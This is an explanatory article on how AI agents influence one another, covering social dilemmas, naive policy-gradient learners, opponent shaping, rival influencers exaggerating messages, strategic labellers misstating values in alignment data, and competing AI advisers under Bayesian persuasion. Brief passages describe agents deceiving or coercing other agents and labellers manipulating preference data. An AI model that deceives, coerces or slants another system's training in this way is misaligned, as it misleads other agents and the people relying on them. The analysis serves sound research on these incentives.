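# How AI agents influence one another: models from game theory, policy-gradient learning and mediation

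## Games, learning agents and the meaning of influence

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a language model that arranges meetings for its user or a trading algorithm that sets prices. When several agents share a task, a market or a conversation, each becomes part of the environment the others respond to. Influence, in the widest sense, is any change one agent causes in what another says, does or learns. Researchers who study influence take most of their tools from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward. Much of the rest comes from models of how opinions spread through groups.

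Influence need not be hostile, or even deliberate. Two pricing programs that each react to the other's last price influence each other without aiming to. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly, to mean one agent deliberately steering another towards an intended outcome. They add that this is often benign, as when agents correct one another or negotiate a deal that suits both sides. Whether influence is welcome depends largely on the outcome the agents reach, which game theory can describe precisely.

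### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and the payoffs that result. A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation that can arise. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does in a given outcome.

The most famous game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story, in which two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to stay silent (cooperate with the other prisoner) or confess (defect). In the table, the first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

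| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A player's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. A's best response is to defect in both cases, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection. Social welfare, usually measured as the sum of the payoffs, is 2 under mutual defection, 6 under mutual cooperation and 4 when only one agent defects. Games like this, in which each agent's own interest leads to an outcome that all like less than mutual cooperation, are called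 social dilemmas.

Flood and Dresher apparently saw the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games, and their players did not settle into constant defection. Some language models don't either. In the experiments in *The Memory Curse* (2026) where models answered without written reasoning, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated practically every time, however many past rounds they could see. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see eighty. So an equilibrium describes incentives, but it can be a poor forecast of what a particular agent will do.

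The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can find a lesser meal alone. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, use a version with these payoffs:

| | B hunts | B gathers |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| A gathers | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents hunt, one that switches to gathering drops from 5 to 4. If both gather, one that switches to hunting drops from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and both agents do better when both hunt. But gathering is safer. Against a partner that is equally likely to hunt or gather, hunting brings 2.5 on average and gathering brings 3.

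Some critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia think the stag hunt is a better model of real cooperation problems than the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that a true prisoner's dilemma has no solution, because the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium. Whether or not they are right, agents need different help in the two games. In both, they have to reach the cooperative outcome, but in a prisoner's dilemma they also need a reason to stay there, which the stag hunt already gives them.

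### Games that go on

Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the same two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Both follow a grim rule, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. An agent that keeps to the rule gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that breaks it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Keeping to the rule is therefore at least as good when γ is 1/3 or more. John Nash described this equilibrium in his comments on a draft of Flood's report. It requires that there be no known last round, because defection is the best move in a last round, hence also in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

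The general result is the folk theorem. Roughly, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) state in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that if the game is long enough, nearly any payoff that is no worse than what a player can secure by itself is possible in some Nash equilibrium. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but the theorem does not determine which of the many equilibria the players will reach.

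Most tasks for AI agents are more complex than a single payoff table played repeatedly. A Markov game adds a state, a description of the current situation, such as the positions of robots in a warehouse or the transcript of a negotiation so far. At each step, every agent picks an action. The state and the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), an agent observes some or all of the state and seeks the policy with the highest expected return. That return depends on every agent's policy, so an agent's best policy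 can change whenever another agent's policy does.

### What a naive learner does

Learning agents rarely jump to a best response. They creep towards it. A policy gradient method shifts the parameters θ of a policy π in the direction that raises the expected return J. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, write that direction, for one agent among several, in a form equivalent to this:

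∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken at step t, and E is the average over many plays of the game. The advantage Aₜ is the expected return after the agents' actions at that step minus the average expected return in that state. After many plays, the agent makes the actions that did better than average more likely and the others less likely. A naive learner is an agent that learns this way while treating the other agents as a fixed part of its environment.

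Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Agent A cooperates with probability p and agent B, independently, with probability q. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives A's expected payoff:

V = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 3q

The derivative of A's expected payoff with respect to p is −1 and does not depend on q, so A raises its payoff by cooperating less, however often B cooperates. B's expected payoff is 1 − q + 3p, so its derivative with respect to q is also −1. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) gives a formula for these derivatives in any two-player, two-action game, and the formula yields −1 for both players here.

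Let both agents start at 0.9 and lower their probabilities by 0.05 at each step. After eighteen steps both always defect, and the expected payoff of each has fallen from 2.8 to 1. Yet each step was an improvement for the agent that took it, given what the other was doing at the time. A's own change adds 0.05 to A's payoff; B's simultaneous change takes away 0.15. (That q cancels exactly is an accident of these numbers. With other prisoner's dilemma payoffs the slope varies with q but stays negative, because defection pays better against a cooperator and also against a defector.)

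A learner can arrive at this without knowing the payoff table or q. Cooperation brings A 3q on average and defection brings 1 + 3q. At p = 0.9, A's overall average is 3q + 0.1, so cooperation has an advantage of −0.1 and defection an advantage of 0.9. A can estimate this gap from enough sampled rounds, and its updates then make defection more likely.

The expression 1 − p + 3q also shows why A would benefit from influencing B. B's choice changes A's payoff by 3 points, while A's own choice changes it by only 1, and a naive learner adjusts only its own choice.

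In the stag hunt, the slope does depend on the partner. It is 3q − 2, which is positive if B hunts more than two thirds of the time and negative if B hunts less. Two naive learners that take small steps end up hunting if their initial probabilities of hunting add up to more than 4/3, and gathering if they add up to less. Only two ninths of possible starting pairs lead to hunting. Huang and colleagues show a similar split for a related learning rule.

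Repeating a game creates many cooperative equilibria, but naive learners mostly fail to reach them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes these equilibria as notoriously difficult to reach by self-interested reward maximisation. Piche and colleagues trained language models from several families as naive learners in three repeated social dilemmas, and greedy play prevailed in all three.

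Wolfe and Plotkin's algebra helps to explain this. Their players use reactive strategies, which set one probability of cooperating after the other player has cooperated and another after the other player has defected. The first probability minus the second is r. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other player receives 3. Each extra unit of cooperation therefore loses an agent 1 point and brings back 3r points, where r is its partner's, so it raises the agent's score only if r exceeds 1/3. If r is lower than that, the gradient points towards defection.

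Selfish learners can still end up cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of 2,500 of them, each playing all the others, in a game where cooperating reduced a player's own payoff by half of what it added to the other player's. When everyone learned at the same rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 around the same mean, it ended near generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and forgives some defections, and payoffs came close to the best possible. This happened because some slow learners still reciprocated strongly after forgiveness had collapsed throughout the population, which eventually made cooperation profitable for the rest. An isolated pair of selfish learners has no other players to restore cooperation in this way and typically ends in mutual defection.

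### Four routes of influence

An agent can affect what another agent believes or says, what it learns, what payoffs or options it has, or what a whole group settles on.

Agents that converse can most obviously influence one another by changing beliefs. Smith and colleagues distinguish persuasion, in which an agent supplies information, arguments or framings that another takes into its reasoning, from deception, in which it plants false premises. How well either works between self-interested agents depends on the game. In the stag hunt above, hunting is A's best response if A expects B to hunt with a probability above two thirds, so a believable message can decide the outcome. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A's best response is the same whatever it believes B will do. Language models are harder to analyse this way, because a forceful message may change a model's answer even when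 no payoff is involved.

Influence on learning takes longer but requires no message, because an agent's behaviour is part of the data from which another agent learns. If agent A reliably answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, a partner that learns from reward can come to find that cooperation brings more reward. Researchers use the term "opponent shaping" for choosing behaviour for its effect on what another agent learns, even if the "opponent" is a partner.

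Threats, payments and new options change the game itself. Smith and colleagues define coercion as changing another agent's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. Payments change the same incentives by adding rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of more than 1 point for cooperating turns the slope of −1 positive, but someone has to keep paying because the slope returns to −1 when the payments stop. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a bonus of slightly more than 2 for hunting makes hunting the best response to anything the other agent does, and the payments can stop once both agents hunt more than two thirds of the time. The payer may be a mediator, a third party that intervenes to improve the outcome. Ivanov and colleagues study a mediator that acts on behalf of whichever agents agree to it.

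In a group, an agent can also influence others through intermediaries. Suppose ten agents revise their answers after reading some of the others' answers. An agent that only two of them read may have the most influence on the group's final answer, provided that those two influence the rest. It can have this influence without trying to persuade anyone.

These routes mix in practice. A threat changes incentives only if its target believes it, and Smith and colleagues point out that threats may work better with a persuasive justification, which helps the target rationalise giving in.

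### Equilibrium, the end of learning and consensus

Agents that stop changing have sometimes, but not always, reached a Nash equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This condition depends only on strategies and payoffs, but whether learning stops also depends on the update rule.

Singh and colleagues proved that in games with two players and two actions each, if gradient learners' strategies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. They may never converge, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. Two gradient learners that start elsewhere circle around it forever, although their average payoffs match those of the equilibrium.

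*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) shows that, in larger classes of games, gradient learners can cycle or end up at points that are not Nash equilibria, and that some games have equilibria which these learners almost surely avoid. A better learning rule may not solve this problem. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report that no known rule both needs little computation at each step and reaches a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game. They conjecture that no such rule exists unless finding equilibria is itself computationally easy. A rule that moves learners directly to an equilibrium would first have to compute that equilibrium.

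Even in the prisoner's dilemma, two learning agents can stay close to mutual cooperation for a very long time, although this outcome, while good for both, is not an equilibrium. This can happen when each agent's probability of cooperating, p, depends on an adjustable parameter θ, commonly through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of A's payoff with respect to θ is then −p(1 − p), which is −0.09 at p = 0.9 and about −0.001 at p = 0.999. The slope shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1 because an agent that hardly ever defects hardly ever finds out what payoff defection brings.

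Ivanov and colleagues start from the point that such good outcomes are fragile. Agents that learn to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards give up their individual goals, and a selfish agent can exploit them. Ivanov and colleagues therefore define cooperation as an equilibrium that is also socially beneficial. This definition is demanding, but it is sensible wherever agents answer to different owners. Requiring social benefit rules out the many equilibria that are bad, such as mutual defection and gathering in the stag hunt.

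Consensus means only that all agents give the same answer. Suppose someone asks five agents for a sum whose correct value is 15. Four answer 12 and the fifth answers 15, but after some discussion the fifth changes its answer to 12. The group now has a consensus on the wrong answer. This wrong consensus is an equilibrium if each agent earns a reward for matching the others, but not if each earns a reward for accuracy, because any of the five would then gain by answering 15.

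## Rival influencers competing for one receiver

Agents can reach a wrong consensus by accident, but often some of them want a particular answer. For example, two political groups may label training data for the same language model, or two drug companies may each offer doctors an AI adviser. In both cases, agents called influencers compete to change the opinion or decision of one person or system, called the receiver.

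Competition between influencers may help or hurt the receiver. Rivals may push each other to send increasingly extreme messages, but each may also reveal what the other wants to hide. Game theorists have modeled both effects, and their models differ mainly in what the receiver does with the messages.

### A receiver that only averages

In *The Battling Influencers Game*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study a receiver that does no thinking at all. Each of n influencers picks a message xᵢ from a common set X of permitted messages. A message can be one number, such as a position on a scale from left to right, or a list of numbers, such as the coordinates by which a language model represents a text. The set X is closed and bounded, so there is a limit to how extreme a message can be, and it is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. The receiver ends up at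 a weighted sum of the messages:

x̂ = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

The weight wᵢ measures how strongly influencer i moves the receiver. For example, a company that can afford more advertising has a larger weight. The term w₀x₀ is background influence that none of the players controls. The receiver computes this sum once, whereas models of group discussion repeat the averaging over many rounds.

Each influencer has a target tᵢ, the point where it would like the receiver to end up, and tries to minimise a loss equal to the squared distance from the receiver to that target:

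ℓᵢ = ‖x̂ − tᵢ‖²

All influencers choose at the same time and know one another's targets and weights. An influencer's loss depends only on where the receiver ends up, so sending a message that misstates its target does not in itself increase that loss.

### A single function that tracks every influencer's incentives

Wu and colleagues look for pure equilibria, which are Nash equilibria in which no player randomises. They find them by showing that the game is a potential game. In a potential game there is one function φ of everyone's actions, the potential, with a special property: whenever one player alone changes its action, φ changes by exactly as much as that player's own loss. Here the potential is

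φ = ‖x̂‖² − 2(w₁t₁·x₁ + … + wₙtₙ·xₙ)

where t·x multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. (For single numbers it is ordinary multiplication.)

We can check the property by expanding influencer i's loss into ‖x̂‖² − 2tᵢ·x̂ + ‖tᵢ‖². Both the loss and φ contain ‖x̂‖² and the term −2wᵢtᵢ·xᵢ, which in the loss comes from −2tᵢ·x̂. The remaining terms in each don't depend on xᵢ, so when only xᵢ changes, the loss and φ change by the same amount.

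Any minimum of φ is therefore an equilibrium. If no change of messages lowers φ, no influencer can lower its own loss by changing only its own messages.

The converse takes more work, because a point that no single player can improve on is not always a minimum. Two players might have to move together to get lower. This can't happen here, for the following reasons:

1. At an equilibrium, a tiny move by one influencer in any permitted direction does not lower φ, to a first approximation.
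2. φ is smooth, so a tiny move by all influencers together changes φ, to a first approximation, by the sum of their separate effects. None of these is negative, so the joint move doesn't lower φ either.
3. φ is convex, because it is a squared length plus terms that are linear in the messages. A convex function never falls below its first-order approximation, so large joint moves don't lower φ.

Every pure equilibrium is therefore a minimum of φ over all combinations of messages (Wu and colleagues cite a general theorem for this step). A continuous function on a closed and bounded set always has a minimum, so the game always has a pure equilibrium. If a convex function has two minima, every point on the line between them is also a minimum, so the game has either one pure equilibrium or infinitely many.

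Influencers could reach an equilibrium by taking turns, each picking its best response to the latest messages. Each change lowers the potential φ, and Wu and colleagues note that the process converges. Gradient learners in matching pennies, by contrast, circle endlessly. Each influencer needs to see the others' messages but doesn't need to know their targets.

The result about exaggeration follows from the slope of φ with respect to one influencer's message, which is 2wᵢ(x̂ − tᵢ). If that message lies in the interior of the message space X, the influencer can move it in any direction, so the slope must be zero at an equilibrium. If the influencer has some weight, this means x̂ = tᵢ, so the receiver is exactly at that influencer's target. This cannot hold for two influencers with different targets, so at most one sends an interior message and the others send messages on the boundary.

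### Two influencers on a line

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two influencers that send numbers between 0 and 6 to a receiver, which averages them. In their first example, the influencers' targets are 1 and 4, on opposite sides of the range's midpoint, 3. Suppose both start by sending their true targets and then take turns responding.

| | Messages | Receiver | Loss of influencer 1 | Loss of influencer 2 | φ |
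|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 1, 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | −10.75 |
| Influencer 1 responds | 0, 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −12 |
| Influencer 2 responds | 0, 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −15 |

Influencer 1 would need to send −2 to bring the average down to 1, so it stops at 0. Influencer 2 would then need to send 8 and stops at 6. Neither can now do better, and the messages 0 and 6 are the only pure equilibrium. In each row, φ and the loss of the influencer that just moved fall by the same amount (1.25 and then 3).

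The exaggeration moves the receiver by only half a point. Compared with mutual honesty, influencer 2 is better off and influencer 1 is worse off, so this is not a social dilemma. With targets of 2 and 4, the messages would again be 0 and 6, and the receiver would land on 3, as it would if both influencers were honest.

In the second example, the targets are 1 and 2, both to the left of the midpoint. Influencer 1 again sends 0. Influencer 2 responds with 4, which makes the average 2, its target. Influencer 1 would like to pull the receiver further left but can't send a message below 0, so the equilibrium is 0 and 4. Influencer 2 wins, but it misrepresents its target rather badly by sending a message to the right of the midpoint.

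In both examples, the receiver ends up at the median of three numbers: the two targets and the midpoint, 3. When the targets are on opposite sides of 3, the receiver therefore ends up at 3, however far from it they are. Anyone who sees the messages 0 and 6 can't tell whether the targets were 0.5 and 5.5, a large disagreement, or 2.9 and 3.1, a very small one.

### How much exaggeration the theorem proves

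Wu and colleagues summarise their theorem as saying that all influencers, except at most one, must exaggerate as much as they can. The proof shows that these influencers send messages on the boundary of the message space, which is no distortion if their targets lie there too. Suppose three influencers have targets 0, 3 and 6, messages must lie between 0 and 6, and the receiver averages them. If all three tell the truth, the receiver lands on 3. The middle influencer is satisfied and the other two cannot push further, so honesty is an equilibrium. The model also allows targets outside the message space. An influencer that wants the receiver at 8 but can send nothing above 6 has to understate its view.

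The theorem also holds only if every influencer has a nonzero weight, a condition the paper does not state. The receiver ignores an influencer with zero weight, so that influencer can send anything.

The two-dimensional example contains a small error. Messages come from a square running from −a to a in both directions, and the targets are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The printed equilibria put influencer 1's message at (−a, −z) and influencer 2's at (a, z), for any z between −a and a. These signs look reversed, because influencer 1 wants the receiver to go right but sends a message on the far left, and it would gain by moving its message right. Swapping the two messages corrects the example and does not affect the theorem.

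In the corrected example, the influencers disagree about the horizontal direction and send messages at opposite extremes. In the vertical direction both want 0, and any pair of messages that cancel out achieves this, including honest ones. So a message on the boundary of a many-dimensional space may be extreme on one issue and truthful on the rest.

The results depend heavily on the set-up, as two variants in the paper show. If an influencer wants to push the receiver as far as possible in some direction, rather than to a particular point, it has an extreme message that is best whatever the others do. If influencers must pick their messages from a finite list, such as the day's news articles, a pure equilibrium still exists, but there can be exponentially many, even with two influencers.

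### Exaggerated training data

Value alignment means training a model to act according to people's values, and much of it relies on people comparing pairs of responses. Wu and colleagues treat those people as the influencers and the training algorithm as the receiver. They test the idea in a simulation with two labellers, where each response is a single number. A labeller has an ideal point θ and gives a response y the reward −(y − θ)². It prefers y to another response y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward for y minus the reward for y′. Each labeller compares 10,000 random pairs, and the algorithm finds the single ideal point that best explains all 20,000 labels.

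Labeller 1's true ideal point is −0.1 and labeller 2's is 0.3, but each may pretend to have any ideal point from −1 to 1. When both are honest, the algorithm arrives at 0.103, almost exactly the average. Labeller 1 then finds it can do better by labelling as if its ideal point were −0.536, which brings the result to −0.101. Labeller 2 responds by pretending its ideal point is 1, which raises the result to 0.209. Labeller 1 then moves its pretended ideal point to −1, and the result becomes 0.024. At that point, neither labeller can get a result closer to its true ideal point by changing its pretence.

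This test is a useful check because the theory for averages predicts the result well, even though the fitting procedure is not programmed to take an average. It is still a toy example, since each labeller can see the other's data and freely relabel all of its own pairs, and no humans or language models take part. A company that audited its labels would make exaggeration harder.

Wu and colleagues conclude that companies or groups supplying alignment data to the same model may have good reason to misstate their values in that data. They suggest that future alignment algorithms should remove this incentive, but leave the design to later work.

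### Taking the median instead

In one dimension, a remedy known for decades is for the receiver to take the median of the messages. Suppose three influencers have the targets 1, 2 and 6. If all are honest, the receiver lands on 2. The influencer with target 1 changes nothing by sending 0, because the median is still 2, and sending anything above 2 moves the receiver further from its target. Likewise, the influencer with target 6 can only move the receiver further from 6, by sending something below 2. The influencer with target 2 already has what it wants. Honesty is a best response whatever the others send, which is a stronger property than Nash equilibrium. This requires only that, on each side of its target, an influencer prefers points nearer to the target.

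Hervé Moulin's *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) characterised the rules for choosing a point on a line that ask people for their favourite point, treat everyone alike and give nobody a reason to misreport. Each of these rules takes the median of people's reports and any fixed messages the designer may add. For instance, a receiver with two influencers could add a fixed message of 3. If the influencers honestly report targets of 1 and 4, the receiver chooses 3. If they honestly report 1 and 2, it chooses 2.

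The averaging receiver ended up in the same places. In these examples, the median removes the exaggeration without changing the outcome. The benefit to the receiver is honest messages, which show how far apart the influencers really are.

Language models have many dimensions, and estimates of what labellers want are noisy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a method that estimates each labeller's reward function and then takes a median separately for each feature. The method is only approximately strategyproof, so a labeller can still gain a little by misreporting. This is mainly because the estimates contain errors and the method chooses cautiously within each labeller's range of plausible estimates.

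How well the median works also depends on what the labellers want. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, analyse labellers who benefit when the system adopts their own report. These labellers gain nothing from an honest report that is far from the middle, and in equilibrium all the reports converge on one point. The reports then no longer show the disagreement that the median was supposed to reveal.

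### A receiver that reasons

A doctor who knows that a drug company built her AI adviser won't simply average its advice with everyone else's. She will ask why the adviser recommends this drug and what it would have recommended otherwise. Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, is the standard model of a receiver like this. A sender knows something about the state of the world that the receiver doesn't. Before learning the facts, the sender commits to a rule that says which message it will send in which state. The receiver knows the rule, works out from the message how probable each state is and takes the action that is best for her. (A platform that decides what its users get to see faces a related design problem.)

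*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a courtroom example to show what happens with rival senders. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. Each cell of the table gives the payoffs of the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, in that order.

| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge convicts | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Judge acquits | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 2 |

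The judge wants the right verdict. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction, and the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal.

If the judge hears nothing, she convicts, because guilt is more likely. She then gets 2 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, or 5/3 on average. A prosecutor who is the only sender therefore does best by revealing nothing.

A defence lawyer who is the only sender can do better than staying silent by committing to a report that always says "innocent" when the defendant is innocent and says it half the time when the defendant is guilty. Innocent defendants reported as "innocent" then make up a third of all cases, and guilty defendants reported as "innocent" make up another third. A judge who hears "innocent" therefore considers guilt and innocence equally likely and, if she breaks ties in favour of the defendant, acquits. She now acquits two thirds of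 all defendants, although only one third are innocent. She knows the rule and draws the right conclusion from the report, but her average payoff is still 5/3, the same as when she heard nothing. All the benefit of the information goes to the lawyer's client.

Hearing both lawyers does not help the judge if each chooses his rule as though the other didn't exist. The prosecutor stays silent, the defence lawyer sends his half-truths, and the judge again gets a payoff of 5/3, compared with the 2 she would get if she knew the facts.

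The result changes once the lawyers take each other into account. If the judge learns the truth, the prosecutor gets 4/3 on average and the defence lawyer gets 2/3, for a total of 2. In every cell of the table, the lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's payoff. So if the judge gets less than 2 on average, the lawyers together also get less than 2, and at least one of them gets less than he would if the truth came out. That lawyer would gain by revealing it, so the judge must get 2 in every equilibrium. With the half-truths above, for example, the prosecutor gets only 2/3 and would double his payoff by telling the judge everything.

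### When the advisers' biases cancel

What makes the argument work is that the judge's payoff is the sum of the lawyers' payoffs. Collina and colleagues generalise this to a user who consults k AI advisers. The user's utility u(a, y) depends on her action a and the unknown state y, and so does each adviser's utility Uᵢ(a, y). All utilities lie between 0 and 1. The weighted-alignment condition says that there are non-negative weights wᵢ and a constant c such that, for every action and state,

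|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The user's utility must be within ε of a weighted sum of the advisers' utilities, apart from a constant that affects no decision. No single adviser's utility has to be close to the user's.

Suppose a doctor must prescribe one of two drugs and cares only about the benefit to the patient. Each drug's maker runs an adviser that values the same benefit but adds 0.2 if the doctor prescribes that maker's drug. The average of the two advisers' utilities is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug she picks. Subtracting 0.1 gives the doctor's utility, so the condition holds exactly with equal weights and c = −0.1.

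If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average exceeds the patient's benefit by 0.1 for either drug and equals it when she prescribes neither. With equal weights, the best constant is −0.05, which leaves an error of 0.05. This error remains because averaging cancels the companies' preferences for their own products but not their shared preference for selling something.

Each adviser commits to a conversation rule, which gives the probability of each possible next message given what the adviser knows and the conversation so far. Collina and colleagues see this as a model of a company that trains and releases a language model with fixed weights. The user observes the rules, perhaps by trying out the models, and then decides how to use them. In the version that is simplest to analyse, she evaluates all the advisers and picks the one that serves her best.

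Let U* be what the user would get from a perfectly aligned adviser, one with exactly her utility function. The theorem guarantees her at least U* − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium. Suppose she were getting less. Any adviser could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use, and she would then pick that adviser. The resulting actions would be the same whichever adviser switched. In an equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so each Uᵢ is at least as high on average as it would be after the switch, and so is their weighted sum. Apart from the constant, that sum is within ε of the user's utility. Replacing the sum with her utility therefore introduces an error of at most ε on each side of the comparison, so she is at most 2ε below U*, which contradicts the assumption.

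An adviser in this model cares about what the user does, even if she consults someone else, but places no value on being chosen in itself. It offers better advice only to avoid the action she would take on a rival's advice.

If the user talks to all the advisers at once, the proof needs a further assumption, because what she learns from an adviser that becomes honest may depend on what the others are telling her. It is enough to assume that one perfectly aligned adviser could teach her which action is best. This rules out conversations that are too short, or permitted messages that are too crude, to convey the answer. Collina and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for a user who reports her beliefs honestly and is more likely to choose better actions, but doesn't always choose the best one.

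### Tests of the condition

Whether real AI advisers satisfy the weighted-alignment condition is an empirical question. Collina and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 mini to simulate a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, then reworded the prompt to simulate 100 imperfect attempts to match that person. The closest match from combining these attempts with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single attempt. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real viewers, the error was about 75% lower.

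A plain average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single model, so the weights matter. The theorem holds even if the user doesn't know the weights, because they appear only in its proof.

The team also tried to reproduce individual Americans' survey answers from the answers of nine language models. The best weighted combination again beat the best single model, and the fit generally improved with more models.

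These results are encouraging, but the theorem requires more than a low mean squared error. Mean squared error is an average over many questions, while ε in the theorem's condition is the largest error over all actions and states, so a combination can do well on average and still be far off in one important case.

Collina and colleagues also show that enough imperfect models will satisfy the condition with high probability if each model's utility function is an independent random draw that is right on average. A plain average of k models meets the condition with probability at least 1 − δ if k exceeds ln(2AY/δ)/(2ε²), where A is the number of actions and Y the number of states. With ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 415 models are enough, and the user is then guaranteed to get within 0.2 of the ideal on a scale from 0 to 1. That number is sufficient but not necessary, and an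 average with well-chosen weights may need far fewer models. However, companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the models' errors are unlikely to be independent, and adding more models does not reduce an error they all share.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria directly for small games with up to six advisers. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound, even in the worst equilibrium, and was often well above it. In most cases, adding just a second adviser raised it significantly. They measured ε only over outcomes that could occur in equilibrium or under ideal advice, which is all the proof requires.

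### Several users and one public model

The model so far has had one user, or many users who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different aims. The paper's result depends on whether providers can treat users differently, as they can with a chatbot that remembers each user, or must offer everyone the same AI model, as they do when anyone can download the weights.

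One constructed example has two providers and two users. Each user wants to name a hidden state correctly, and will give up if she has no information. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 names the state correctly and 2/3 if user 2 gives up. Provider 2 has the same gains with the users swapped.

With public models, anything that provider 1 tells user 1 also reaches user 2. If both providers reveal nothing, each gets 2/3. A provider that reveals the state gets only 1/3, so there is an equilibrium in which the users learn nothing, although both providers know the state.

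With personalised models, provider 1 can inform user 1 alone. If the other provider still reveals nothing, this raises provider 1's payoff from 2/3 to 1 and lowers provider 2's to 0. Provider 2 has the same incentive to inform user 2, and if both act on it, each gets 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the providers, and it benefits the users. Collina and colleagues compare it to a classic result in economics, in which firms that can set a separate price for each customer compete away their profits.

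More generally, they show that personalised competition gives each user nearly what a perfectly aligned adviser could give her using only the information that the providers share. This requires a condition similar to the one for a single user, but each provider's utility must also split into separate parts for separate users. Public models need a stronger condition, in which each provider's utility is close to a non-negative combination of the users' utilities. In survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the errors for the stronger condition were about 40% larger than for the personalised one. Even where the stronger condition holds, one new user with unusual preferences can spoil the result for the others, which can't happen when the models are personalised.

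### Why competition distorts in one model and helps in the other

The two kinds of receiver can face the same influencers. Suppose the receiver wants to match an unknown number y. Influencer 1 wants the receiver to end up 1.5 below y, and influencer 2 wants it to end up 1.5 above. If y is 2.5, their targets are 1 and 4, as in the first example on the line.

The receiver that averages gets the messages 0 and 6 and ends up at 3. It ends up at 3 for any y between 1.5 and 4.5, because the influencers' targets are then on opposite sides of the midpoint. Both influencers know y, but none of that information reaches the receiver.

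The biases cancel for the receiver who reasons. If she picks a, the average of the two influencers' squared losses is (a − y)² + 2.25, which is her own squared error plus a constant. The weighted-alignment condition therefore holds exactly, and in equilibrium she learns y.

In this example, however, even a single influencer would reveal y, so the disclosure results from the receiver's reasoning and the influencer's commitment, not from competition. The receiver knows the influencer's rule and corrects for any predictable slant, so the influencer can't shift her estimate in its favour on average. Concealment only makes her less accurate, which leaves the influencer worse off too. The averaging receiver never makes this correction, so every exaggeration benefits the influencer, and a rival's exaggeration gives it a reason to exaggerate more.

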